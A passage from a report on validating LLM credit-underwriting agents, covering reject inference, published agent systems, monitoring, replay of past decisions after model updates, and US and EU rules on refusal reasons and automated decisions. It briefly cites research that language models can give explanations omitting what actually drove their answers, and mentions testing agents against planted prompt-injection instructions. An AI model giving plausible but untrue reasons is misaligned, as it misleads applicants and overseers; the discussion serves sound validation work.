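The bank's default rate was 35 in 700, or 5%. Among the agent's approvals with a known outcome, the rate is 20 in 670, or 3%. The agent would also have approved 60 people whom the bank refused, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Including them, the agent's default rate would be between 2.7%, if all 60 repaid, and 11%, if none did. It would be higher than the bank's if 17 or more of them defaulted, which can't be determined from these records.

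Reject inference methods estimate the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants. One approach assumes that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same recorded figures. That assumption fails if an officer refused people because of something that isn't in the records. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that reject inference then relies entirely on expert judgment and that nobody can test whether the method is appropriate.

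Refused applicants' repayment records with other lenders are more useful evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used credit reports to check whether people refused US mortgages fell behind on other debts within 24 months. As expected, they defaulted more often than approved applicants. But someone who keeps up with a credit card might still have struggled with a mortgage. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) also notes that buying this repayment data may be unrealistic for some lenders.

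The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the bank would normally refuse, and see who repays. Some will default, but the bank can limit its losses by lending them small amounts.

#### Agreement with past decisions

A high rate of agreement with the bank's officers does not show that the agent decides well, though a bank may rely on it because repayment data are so incomplete. In the example, the agent and the bank agree on 910 of the 1,000 applications, or 91%. An agent that copied every past decision would score 100% but would repeat all 35 bad loans and any bias in the officers' refusals.

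Some disagreement is also a good sign. The agent would have refused 30 applicants whom the bank approved, and half of those defaulted. Hardly any lender could make money on such loans, yet a test of agreement counts all 30 refusals against the agent. Disagreements are mainly useful for identifying files to re-examine. If the agent refused the bakery and the officer approved it because of the roadworks letter, the validator has found a specific weakness to investigate.

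### Three published systems and their tests

#### CredWise

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that follows the design favoured above. A conventional credit model estimates the chance of default, while other components search the lending policy and query a database. A router sends each request to the right component, and a person makes the lending decision.

Tiwari trained the credit model on 1.1 million Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016, used 2017 for validation and kept 2018 for the final test. On the 2018 loans, its AUC was 0.711 and its Brier score was 0.127. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Assigning every borrower the 2018 default rate of 15.75% would have scored 0.133. The model therefore ranks borrowers usefully, but its probabilities are only slightly better than that constant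 guess. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 22,091 borrowers as likely to default, and 26% of them defaulted.

These results have other weaknesses. The data include only loans that Lending Club approved, and Tiwari left out any that borrowers had neither repaid nor defaulted on. Most three- and five-year loans from 2018 were probably still running when the records ended, which would explain why only 56,311 loans from that year remained in the data, a third of the number for 2017. The loans that finished early enough to be included aren't typical. The inputs also include the interest rate and grade that Lending Club had assigned, so the model relies on an assessment that another lender would have to make for itself.

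The tests of the agent's own parts were small. The router chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 13%. All six database queries succeeded, but with so few queries the upper limit on the failure rate is still 39%. Tiwari ran the complete workflow on one applicant and acknowledges that this shows only that the parts connect.

#### MASCA

Jajoo and colleagues compared their team of agents only with other LLM set-ups, so the study can't show whether a conventional model would have done better. However, the published figures allow a comparison with simply approving everyone. The best version classified 60% of the 200 German applicants correctly. Together with its precision of 65.48% and recall of 83.33%, this implies that 132 of the applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have scored 66%.

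A bank can't sensibly approve everyone, and accuracy gives the same weight to a bad loan and a lost customer. But the system's refusals don't look useful. The figures imply that it refused 32 applicants, of whom only 10 (31%) were bad risks. Bad risks made up 34% of all 200 applicants, so choosing refusals at random would have done about as well.

The paper also seems to have swapped precision and recall for some of its baselines. For GPT-4o without the team of agents, the published figures are consistent with 132 good risks only if the two are switched back. That would mean GPT-4o approved 65 applicants, far too few to fit the over-approval that Jajoo and colleagues describe.

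A larger test on 2,690 Lending Club loans was more encouraging. The team of agents judged 66.67% of the loans correctly, compared with about 61% for single models. Approving everyone would again have scored higher, at about 81%. But roughly 31% of the borrowers the agents refused were bad risks, compared with 19% of all borrowers, so the agents picked out bad risks somewhat better than chance.

#### Uncertainty thresholds

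In *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025) trained five language models to decide whether to fund small businesses, using 8,400 short financial reports. The best model, Llama 3 8B, reached an F1 score of 0.816.

That score measures how well the model predicted a "fund" or "reject" label, not whether the business repaid, so it has the same limits as agreement with past decisions. The study includes no conventional credit model for comparison. One result suggests a mistake in the set-up. BERT, the weakest model, had a correlation of −0.543 with the correct labels, so reversing its answers would have made it better than two of the other four models.

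Three experts rated 70 of the decisions and their explanations over three rounds of retraining. Sachan and colleagues summarise the ratings with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance. Kappa is a poor measure of the model's quality, because three experts who all rejected the same decisions would agree perfectly.

The study's most useful idea is to let the model handle only cases where it shows little uncertainty, as measured by entropy and perplexity. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over several answers, and perplexity is high when it predicts the text poorly. Llama 3 would handle cases with entropy below 0.164 and perplexity below 47.824, and a person would handle the rest. However, the paper reports an average entropy of 1.1 for the same model, so either Llama 3 would handle few cases or the two entropy figures use different scales.

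A lender would need to know how often the decisions that pass the uncertainty threshold are wrong, which Sachan and colleagues don't report. The average error rate over all cases isn't a substitute for this figure. A model can be wrong without being uncertain, for example if it has learned that every wire transfer is international. A bank that wanted to use such a threshold could draw 300 independent cases from those that passed and check them by hand.

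### Ongoing monitoring

The agent and its applicants both change after validation. SR 26-2 advises banks to keep checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients and markets change. The bank can track how often staff correct the fields the agent extracts, how often its tool calls fail, how many documents it requests and what share of applicants it recommends. Sudden changes are worth investigating even if nobody has complained.

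Lenders often measure changes in a model's inputs with the population stability index. With pᵢ for the share of applicants who were in group i when the bank validated the model and qᵢ for the share now, it is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

If phone photographs rise from 20% of uploaded bank statements to 40%, and PDFs fall from 80% to 60%, the population stability index is about 0.20. Many practitioners treat values above 0.25 as a large shift, but an agent that reads photographs badly could be making too many errors well before the index reaches that level.

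A shift in the inputs is a reason to test again, but it doesn't prove that performance has fallen. In Tiwari's data, the index for borrowers' credit utilization rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, while the model's AUC hardly changed.

The bank should also keep a fixed set of test files and run the agent on them after every change to the LLM, instructions, tools or policy, since an update can change decisions. It needs to add new files regularly, or developers will gradually tune the agent to the old ones.

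### Effective challenge

Under SR 26-2, the people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to force changes. For an underwriting agent, one person will rarely have all the expertise. A credit officer can see that the agent's memo ignores a borrower's lease but may not know how to test whether the agent resists prompt injection. An engineer may know how to run that test but miss the lease. Standing is easier to check. If the validators find that the agent counts owners' transfers as sales and the bank launches it anyway, their review was not an effective challenge.

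The challengers should also examine the tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei found nine defects in earlier versions of the evaluation described above, although each version had passed all its own checks. One version passed 41 of 41 even though a comparison never ran the system it was supposed to test and therefore always succeeded. The instructions in an earlier version contained hints about the answers. A bank can look for such faults by putting known errors in the agent's output and seeing whether the tests catch them.

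Banks may want to use another agent for some of the validation. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's design, such an agent can propose findings and further tests, but it can't waive a required test or approve a model. The bank should also run it on a different LLM from the one the underwriting agent uses.

### Validating a vendor's agent

For purchased models, SR 26-2 lets a bank use an outside validator and advises the bank to learn about the model's design, development data and performance. With a purchased agent, two companies often keep some of this information secret. The vendor may withhold the agent's instructions and orchestration, and the LLM's supplier may not tell the vendor or the bank what was in the training data.

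The bank can still test what the agent does, and it should use its own loan files to do so. A vendor's results on clean PDFs from large companies are weak evidence of how well the agent will read a florist's photographed receipts. The bank should withhold some files from the vendor so the vendor can't tune the product to them. If the bank adds its own lending policy or instructions, it has to test the customised version, because the vendor tested a different system.

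The contract has to guarantee the bank logs of every tool call, disclosure of the exact LLM version, notice before changes, and permission to attack the system with planted instructions. The bank should also have the vendor keep the version fixed during the test. If the vendor replaces the LLM after file 150, the bank will have tested two different systems on 150 files each, and even if it finds no errors, the upper limit on each system's error rate will be about 2%.

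## Reproducing a past decision and giving the true reasons for it

Vendor updates also cause trouble for decisions the bank has already made. Suppose an agent refuses the bakery's loan in March, the vendor replaces the LLM in June, and the owner disputes the refusal in September. To defend the decision, the bank may have to establish four things:

- whether the system returns the same answer each time it processes the file today
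- whether that is the answer it returned in March
- whether it goes through the same steps to get there
- whether the reason the bank gave the owner was what actually led to the refusal

A replay runs the past case again to see whether the system reaches the recorded decision. It may succeed on one of these points and fail on another. Han uses "verifiability gap" to mean the difference between the evidence needed to check a past decision and the evidence the bank still has. Han ran four studies of how this gap arises.

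The studies are small and come from a single-author preprint of August 2026. Two of them use 32 invented cases, of which only eight concern credit; the rest are about trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. Most of the agents run on Llama models with three or eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models a bank would probably buy. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

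### The same answer today

Han measures repeatability as the share of runs that return the most common answer, averaged over all cases. If five runs on the bakery's file produce four refusals and one referral to an officer, the file scores 0.8. With three possible answers, the most common one must account for at least a third of the runs, so even a system that answers at random scores well above zero.

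LLMs generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A small Llama model on a local computer scored 1.000 with temperature at zero, both as a single agent and as a team of ten. When Han left the temperature unset and varied the seed, the number that starts the random draws, the scores fell to 0.912 for one agent and 0.794 for ten. With neither setting fixed, they were 0.831 and 0.744.

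A bank that rents a model over the internet may not have these controls. Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, rejects any request that sets the temperature. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts one, but even with the temperature at zero and the release fixed, it departed from its usual answer in 1 of 320 runs. Opus 5 departed from its usual answer in 1 of 960 runs. Han presents these as counterexamples, not error rates, since one deviation is too few to estimate a rate. The Opus deviation turned a clear approval into a referral and cited a single past delinquency as the reason, and an officer who saw only that run would have found nothing odd about it.

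Repeatability is also easy to achieve by giving everyone the same answer. In another study, Han took 32 real applications for home-equity credit from a dataset published by FICO, the credit-scoring company. A conventional model had refused 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. To measure how far a system distinguishes between applicants, Han uses

D = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ ÷ ln 3

where qᵢ is the share of applications for which decision i was the most common result. D is 0 if every applicant gets the same decision and 1 if the three decisions are equally common. For 30 refusals and 2 referrals it is 0.213.

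| System | Repeatability | Files with identical records in every run | Most common decisions | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one agent, temperature zero | 1.000 | 32 of 32 | 32 approved | 0.000 |
| Llama 3B, ten agents, temperature zero | 0.981 | 21 of 32 | 15 refused, 15 referred, 2 approved | 0.804 |
| Llama 3B, one agent, temperature unset | 0.863 | 0 of 32 | 32 approved | 0.000 |
| Llama 3B, ten agents, temperature unset | 0.619 | 0 of 32 | 19 refused, 13 referred | 0.615 |
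| Llama 3B, fifty agents, temperature unset | 0.744 | 0 of 32 | 30 refused, 2 referred | 0.213 |
| Llama 8B, one agent, temperature unset | 0.888 | 0 of 32 | 31 approved, 1 referred | 0.127 |
| Llama 8B, fifty agents, temperature unset | 0.831 | 0 of 32 | 30 referred, 2 refused | 0.213 |

The system in the top row is perfectly repeatable because it approves all 32 applicants, including the 12 whom the conventional model refused. A bank that monitored only repeatability would therefore give it the highest possible score.

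The invented cases showed a similar pattern. As Han added agents, repeatability fell from 0.912 with one to 0.750 with five, then recovered to 0.875 with forty. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which a single agent had cleared. Going from one agent to forty also reduced differentiation by 68% for Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model. Few lenders would use forty agents. A larger team also has more text to read and more agents working side by side, so the study can't isolate the effect of a longer chain. A low D can sometimes be correct. If every applicant in a sample is sound, a good system should approve them all, so a bank needs test files that call for different decisions.

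### The same answer as in March

Han tested how model updates affect past decisions by running the same 32 invented cases, with the same instructions, through four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release agreed with the first on every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906). With so few cases, the true rate of changed decisions could be from about 2% to 25%.

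Every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". A bank still has to account for the old answers, even though the newer ones may well be better. The cases that changed in the third release were different from those that changed in the fourth, so a bank could not use a stable overall rate of change to identify which past files to re-examine.

Updates to ordinary statistical models cause the same problem. Han trained a logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores, on 5,808 records from the FICO dataset, then retrained it on 7,745 with the same code and cut-offs. On 1,937 other applications, the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, was 0.7901 for the old version and 0.7899 for the new one, but 23 decisions (1.2%) changed. At this rate, a bank with 20,000 applications a year would see about 240 changes.

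Case 2270 was one of the 23. The model approves applicants with a risk score below 0.45, refers those from 0.45 up to 0.55, and refuses those at 0.55 or above. The old version scored this applicant at 0.5580 and refused. The new version scored the same applicant at 0.5488 and referred the case to an officer. The old score was above the refusal cut-off by

0.5580 − 0.5500 = 0.0080

and the update lowered it by

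0.5580 − 0.5488 = 0.0092

A decision changes only when the score crosses a cut-off. All 23 cases started within 0.0161 of a cut-off, and their scores moved no further than a typical applicant's. Different cut-offs would not have avoided the problem, because at least 14 decisions changed with each of the 39 pairs Han tried.

Case 2270 is repeatable because each version returns the same score every time, but the new version alone cannot reproduce the original decision. If the bank has deleted the old version, an auditor who runs the case gets a referral. Any explanation from the new version would describe that referral, which the applicant never received.

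### The same steps

Rearranging the agents can change decisions even if the LLM stays the same. In Han's test at temperature zero, a single agent and a ten-agent team each repeated their own answers on every run, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 invented cases. Each case allowed two or three possible answers, so two systems choosing at random would have agreed on between a third and a half of them.

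The same answer can also come from different steps. With the temperature unset, the ten-agent team's written record changed from run to run at every stage in all 32 cases, but its final answer changed in only 25 and stayed the same in the other seven.

Some of those differences could be only in wording, so Han also compared just the numbers and recommended actions in each agent's output. By that standard, a single Llama 3B agent repeated its steps in 25% of cases and a single Llama 8B agent in 9.4%. No team of five or more agents repeated its steps in any case. Part of this drop is expected because larger teams have more steps that must all match. If each of eleven independent steps had an 80% chance of matching, all eleven would match only about 9% of the time. The comparison also ignores units and negation, so it can miss real differences and report trivial ones.

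### Why a fluent memo may not state the real cause

An LLM writes a reason as it writes any other text, by choosing words that fit what came before. Once the draft memo contains "refuse" and a coverage ratio of 1.20, weak cash flow fits as an explanation, whether or not it contributed to the refusal. Han cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that language models can leave out of their explanations what changed their answers. In credit, Gemma 2 9B's explanation of how it used borrowers' debts did not match its estimates.

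In a team of agents, the decider can also give a reason that fits the summary it received but is wrong about the bakery. If the summary omits the roadworks letter, the decider might cite an "unexplained gap in deposits" even though the letter in the file explains the gap.

Han measured repeatability but did not test whether the LLMs' explanations were true. The only reasons Han tested were those for the refusal in case 2270, which came from the logistic regression.

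### Changing one input

A stated reason can be tested as a prediction. If the bank refused the bakery because its cash flow was too low, the system should stop refusing when the cash flow is higher and everything else is the same. Han tested case 2270 this way on the old version of the model. Changing any one of three inputs alone lowered the score below 0.55 and turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

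Case 2270 was an easy test, though, because the score had to fall by only 0.0080. Almost any improvement in an input that affected the score might have been enough. A harder test would also change the inputs that the stated reasons leave out, to see whether they matter as much or more.

An LLM needs several runs for each change because its answers vary. Suppose the memo blames the bakery's low cash flow, and the bank runs three versions of the file through the original agent 20 times each. (The results are invented.)

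| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with a coverage ratio of 1.20 | 19 |
| Cash flow raised so that the ratio is 1.30 | 18 |
| Same yearly deposits, spread evenly with no six-week gap | 4 |

The memo gives low cash flow as the reason for the refusal, but the test does not support this. Raising cash flow makes almost no difference, while removing the gap in deposits prevents most of the refusals. An owner who is asked about the gap can explain it with the letter about the roadworks, but one who reads only that cash flow is too low might apply for a smaller loan and be refused again.

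For this test, the bank has to change every document that contains the figure, or the agent may react to the mismatch between them. If low cash flow and the gap would each have been enough for a refusal, correcting either one alone would not change the decision, and the bank might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It would have to correct both together as well. The bank also has to run the test on the system that made the decision, because a test on the June replacement would show only what the replacement responds to.

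### The US duty to give specific reasons

Regulation B requires the reasons a US lender gives for refusing a loan to be true. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the adverse action notice. For some business borrowers, depending on their revenue, the lender only has to respond within a reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable. The regulation does not accept vague reasons, such as the lender's internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

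The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender must draw the reasons from different sources depending on how it reached its decision.

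| How the bank came to refuse the bakery | What the reasons must describe |
|---|---|
| A rule automatically refused any coverage ratio below 1.25 | The coverage ratio |
| The credit score was too low | Factors that the score actually used |
| The score was high enough, but an officer refused after reviewing the file | Factors that the officer actually reviewed |
| The score was in a grey band, and an officer then refused | Factors from both the score and the review |

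For credit scores, the commentary accepts several ways to pick the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed. If those applicants average 70 points for payment history and 55 for years in business, and the bakery gets 30 and 40, it falls short by 40 points on payment history and 15 on years in business, so payment history is the first reason to give.

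An LLM has no such points to compare, and the commentary has no category for an agent that weighs a whole file. The lender must still meet the general requirement to describe the factors actually considered. A bank could adapt the accepted method by replacing the bakery's inputs one at a time with values typical of applicants who barely passed, then checking which replacement prevents the most refusals. No regulator has endorsed this for agents, but it would at least base the notice on something the system did.

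The true reasons for a refusal are less clear when a loan officer decides from an agent's memo. If the officer refuses because the memo reports weak cash flow, a notice citing "insufficient cash flow" accurately describes what the officer reviewed. But the agent may have put cash flow at the top of the memo, and left out the applicant's strengths, because of something else in the file. The notice would then give the officer's reason but omit what led the agent to write the memo that way.

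Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in a refusal and the key factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give the specific reasons for the refusal.

#### Which CFPB circulars are in force

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had explained how these duties apply to complex models, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In Circular 2022-03, it had told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for refusal notices.

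The CFPB's Circular 2026-03 may not exist. Searches found only one report of it, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine. The column says that the CFPB issued the circular on 5 May 2026 and that it holds lenders responsible for accurate reasons even when a model is proprietary or "uninterpretable". Searches found no copy on the CFPB's site. The description closely resembles Circular 2022-03, so the column may have the wrong number and date. A bank should not cite Circular 2026-03 until a copy is found.

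The bank's duty doesn't depend on any of these circulars. NCLC (2025) argues that the mass withdrawal did not change the underlying law, since the CFPB did not claim that any particular document had misstated it. The 2026 changes to Regulation B also seem not to have changed the notice requirement. Greenberg Traurig lists the core changes as disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The commentary on accurate reasons was still on the CFPB's site in August 2026, a month after the changes took effect.

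### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the EU, people can ask how an automated decision about them was made. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

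That explanation was useless to CK, and it didn't fit the result. The score she eventually saw was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included other scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

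The CJEU settled on a duty to explain. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site. The explanation has to be good enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release. The company can keep the algorithm itself from the customer. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two interests, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. (The title is a machine translation, and "need not" would be closer to the ruling.)

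The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The one-input test measures this, so a bank that runs the test to check its own reasons would already have most of the material for such an explanation.

The EU right covers fewer cases than the US duty but requires a fuller explanation. It protects people, so an incorporated bakery could not use it for its own data. It also covers only automated decisions, although according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court's earlier SCHUFA ruling held that these can include a score on which someone else "draws strongly". The right extends to the procedure behind the decision, while a US lender can name a factor without explaining further. Both sets of rules depend on the word "actually", so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would satisfy neither.

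### What to keep, and what hosted models prevent

Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of an application, usually for 25 months for consumer credit and 12 months for business credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that this applies even to applications the borrower never completes. A bank could meet the requirement with a folder of documents and still be unable to run the bakery's case again.

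Han proposes that banks keep everything needed to run it. For the bakery's refusal in March, that would mean:

- the data the agent used, and the exact replies from tools such as the credit score and the calculator
- the model itself, in a form the bank can run
- the temperature and the seed
- whatever each agent passed to the next
- the policy cut-offs in force that day

Han uses information theory to set a lower bound on how much a record must hold. Once the decision is known, some uncertainty remains about how the system reached it, and the record must contain at least enough information to resolve that uncertainty. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways, the record needs at least three bits, since 2³ = 8. Meeting this bound isn't sufficient, because the information must also be relevant. A thousand pages of server logs won't explain the refusal if none of them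 records that an agent dropped the roadworks letter.

A bank that rents a model can store every input and output, but not the model itself. The provider decides how long each release stays available and which settings customers can control. Fixing the version by name is a sensible precaution, but the single deviation Han found with Claude Haiku 4.5 occurred on a fixed release. Han concludes that a bank can improve its explanations without the provider's help, but needs that help to ensure it can replay a decision.

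The explanations also depend partly on the provider, because testing a reason requires the original system. A bank that rents its model should therefore test its reasons when it refuses the loan, while that version of the model is still available, and file the results with the decision. Checking five possible reasons 20 times each would take 100 extra runs, which is affordable for a business loan but perhaps not for a small credit card. Alternatively, the bank can use a rules engine or a conventional credit model to make the refusal. It can keep either one indefinitely, and the LLM then only supplies figures that someone can check against the documents.

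Preservation takes storage and computing power, and a bank that keeps the same model version goes without improvements for as long as it does so. Han expects a permanent trade-off between keeping a system checkable and keeping it fast and flexible, but has not measured its size.

#### Many lenders on the same system

When lenders share a system, one update can affect past decisions at all of them. Han studied how much US mortgage lenders already share systems, using federal records from 2019 to 2023 for the six states with the most filings. The records cover 24,439,380 decisions by 4,487 lenders, and about 16.6 million of them involved an automated underwriting system.

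Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor together handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated decisions each year. Desktop Underwriter alone handled at least 55.8% every year. Of the 2,376 lenders that used such systems, 35.9% sent more than 99% of their automated decisions through just one.

The count shows that lenders depend on the same few systems, but the records don't cover model versions or whether a lender can replay an old case, so they don't show whether any lender lost the ability to check a past decision. These systems also aren't LLM agents. But if banks come to rent their underwriting agents from two or three AI companies, they will depend on those companies in much the same way, with less say over when the models change.

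### Renewed approval after changes

Banks usually review a model on a schedule that depends on its risk. Han argues that an agent's authority should need fresh approval whenever something important changes, such as the LLM, the arrangement of agents or the settings that a provider makes available, because each change can suddenly end the bank's ability to reproduce earlier decisions. A bank that kept the whole system can still reproduce a refusal from two years ago, but after an update it may be unable to reproduce one from the day before.

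Before switching versions, a bank can start by comparing the old and new ones on the fixed test files it uses for ongoing monitoring. Case 2270 suggests adding recent real applications that were close to a cut-off, where an update is most likely to change the decision. After the comparison, someone with the authority to decide determines whether the agent may continue to act within its present limits.

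Renewing approval could become a burden if vendors update their models every few weeks, and a bank could reasonably review a change quickly if it alters no decisions. Han's proposal is also still a theory at the level of whole organisations. The four studies show that updates can break replay, but none examined a bank that had adopted renewed approval or whether it made better decisions as a result.

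If the bank can neither preserve the system nor get the old version from its provider, Han leaves it the choice of running a model on its own computers or delegating less. For the bakery, delegating less could mean that the agent assembles the file and calculates the ratio, while an officer decides and records the reasons the same day.

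## Which decisions a credit officer must keep

A bank's policy can assign every loan decision to an officer while the agent makes most of them in practice. If the officer has five minutes for the bakery's file and opens only the memo, the agent has probably made the decision, even if the officer signs it.

### What final authority means

An officer has final authority over a loan if four conditions hold:

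- The officer sees the evidence, including the original documents behind the agent's memo.
- The officer has the time and competence to assess it.
- The officer may depart from the agent's recommendation without penalty.
- The officer answers for the result.

Time is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 applications a year and assigns one officer, who works 1,600 hours, to decide them. The officer has 4.8 minutes per file, which is enough to read a memo but not twelve bank statements. At 45 minutes per file, the bank would need more than nine officers.

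Penalties for overriding the agent can be harder to see. If accepting the agent's refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a page of justification, a busy officer will reverse fewer refusals. Officers are also likely to reverse fewer refusals if the bank investigates defaults only on loans where the officer overrode the agent.

Making someone answer for the result is unfair if they lack the other three conditions. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning from medicine about a "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for the failures of a system they could not control. An officer who must sign 100 memos a day is in that position.

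Signing off is a weaker role than deciding, because the officer confirms only that the agent completed its steps and that the loan is within the bank's limits, without forming a view of the borrower. When officers review a sample of applications, they test the system but don't decide the loans. If they re-examine 5% of 20,000 applications, nobody has looked at the other 19,000.

An officer who hears appeals may have full authority over those cases, but many cases are never appealed. If an agent wrongly refuses 50 applicants and one in ten of them appeals, the officer can correct at most five of those refusals. Borrowers whom the agent wrongly approved have little reason to appeal.

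### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's explanatory text cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The main ruling on credit scores is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

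The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out, the court relied on the German court's statement that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is too low.

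Under the ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition, and it applies even if the applicant never invokes it. A lender can automate the decision only if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the applicant has given explicit consent

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

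SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle whether an officer who nearly always follows the bank's own agent has made the decision. European data protection authorities had already addressed that situation in guidance from 2018. They don't count a token review, and they expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A careful officer will usually agree with a good agent, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that a review was token. The bank also needs records of what the officer examined.

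Automated decisions also face tighter limits on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The lender can use these data in such a decision only with explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest. A scorecard with fixed inputs can leave them out, but an agent that reads whole bank statements also reads any donations to a church or payments to a clinic.

An incorporated bakery can't rely on Article 22, just as it can't rely on the right to an explanation, although the bank may have scored its owner personally as a guarantor. If the owner is instead a sole trader, refusing the loan is a decision about the owner.

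### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, negotiating through the Council, seem to have resisted that change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to remove the change.

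The Council kept a smaller change that could matter to lenders. An applicant can currently argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract if an employee could have made the decision. That argument would fail under a draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), because a lender could automate the decision even if a person could also make it. The draft restates the right not to be subject to automated decisions, so the prohibition would remain, but the contract exception would be easier to use.

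The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament's members agree their own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. The wording may therefore change again, and Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a new text.

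### Other European rules

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard its output and stop it. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026).

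The AI Act requires people to oversee the system, but it doesn't require an officer to decide every loan. One person could oversee an agent that handles thousands of applications. The Act has an exemption for preparatory work, but it excludes systems that profile people. Evaluating an applicant's finances from personal data is profiling, so an agent that does this doesn't qualify, even if it only drafts memos.

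The EU's revised consumer credit directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

The European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination, which have applied since June 2021, also cover loans to businesses. Under them, a bank should understand its automated models and their limits, define the authority of everyone who takes credit decisions, and have ways to override a model or escalate a case. The guidelines don't require a person to decide each loan. Banks must make every effort to comply, although the guidelines are weaker than legislation.

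The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and its provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. UK lenders may now generally automate significant decisions about people, with tighter conditions for sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that an officer merely signed would still count as automated.

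### US rules

No general US federal law requires a human to decide a loan application. Federal law requires lenders to give true and specific reasons for a refusal and forbids discrimination, whether an officer or a machine decides. Regulation B has long covered automated decisions, with separate provisions for lenders that use statistical scoring and those that rely on judgment.

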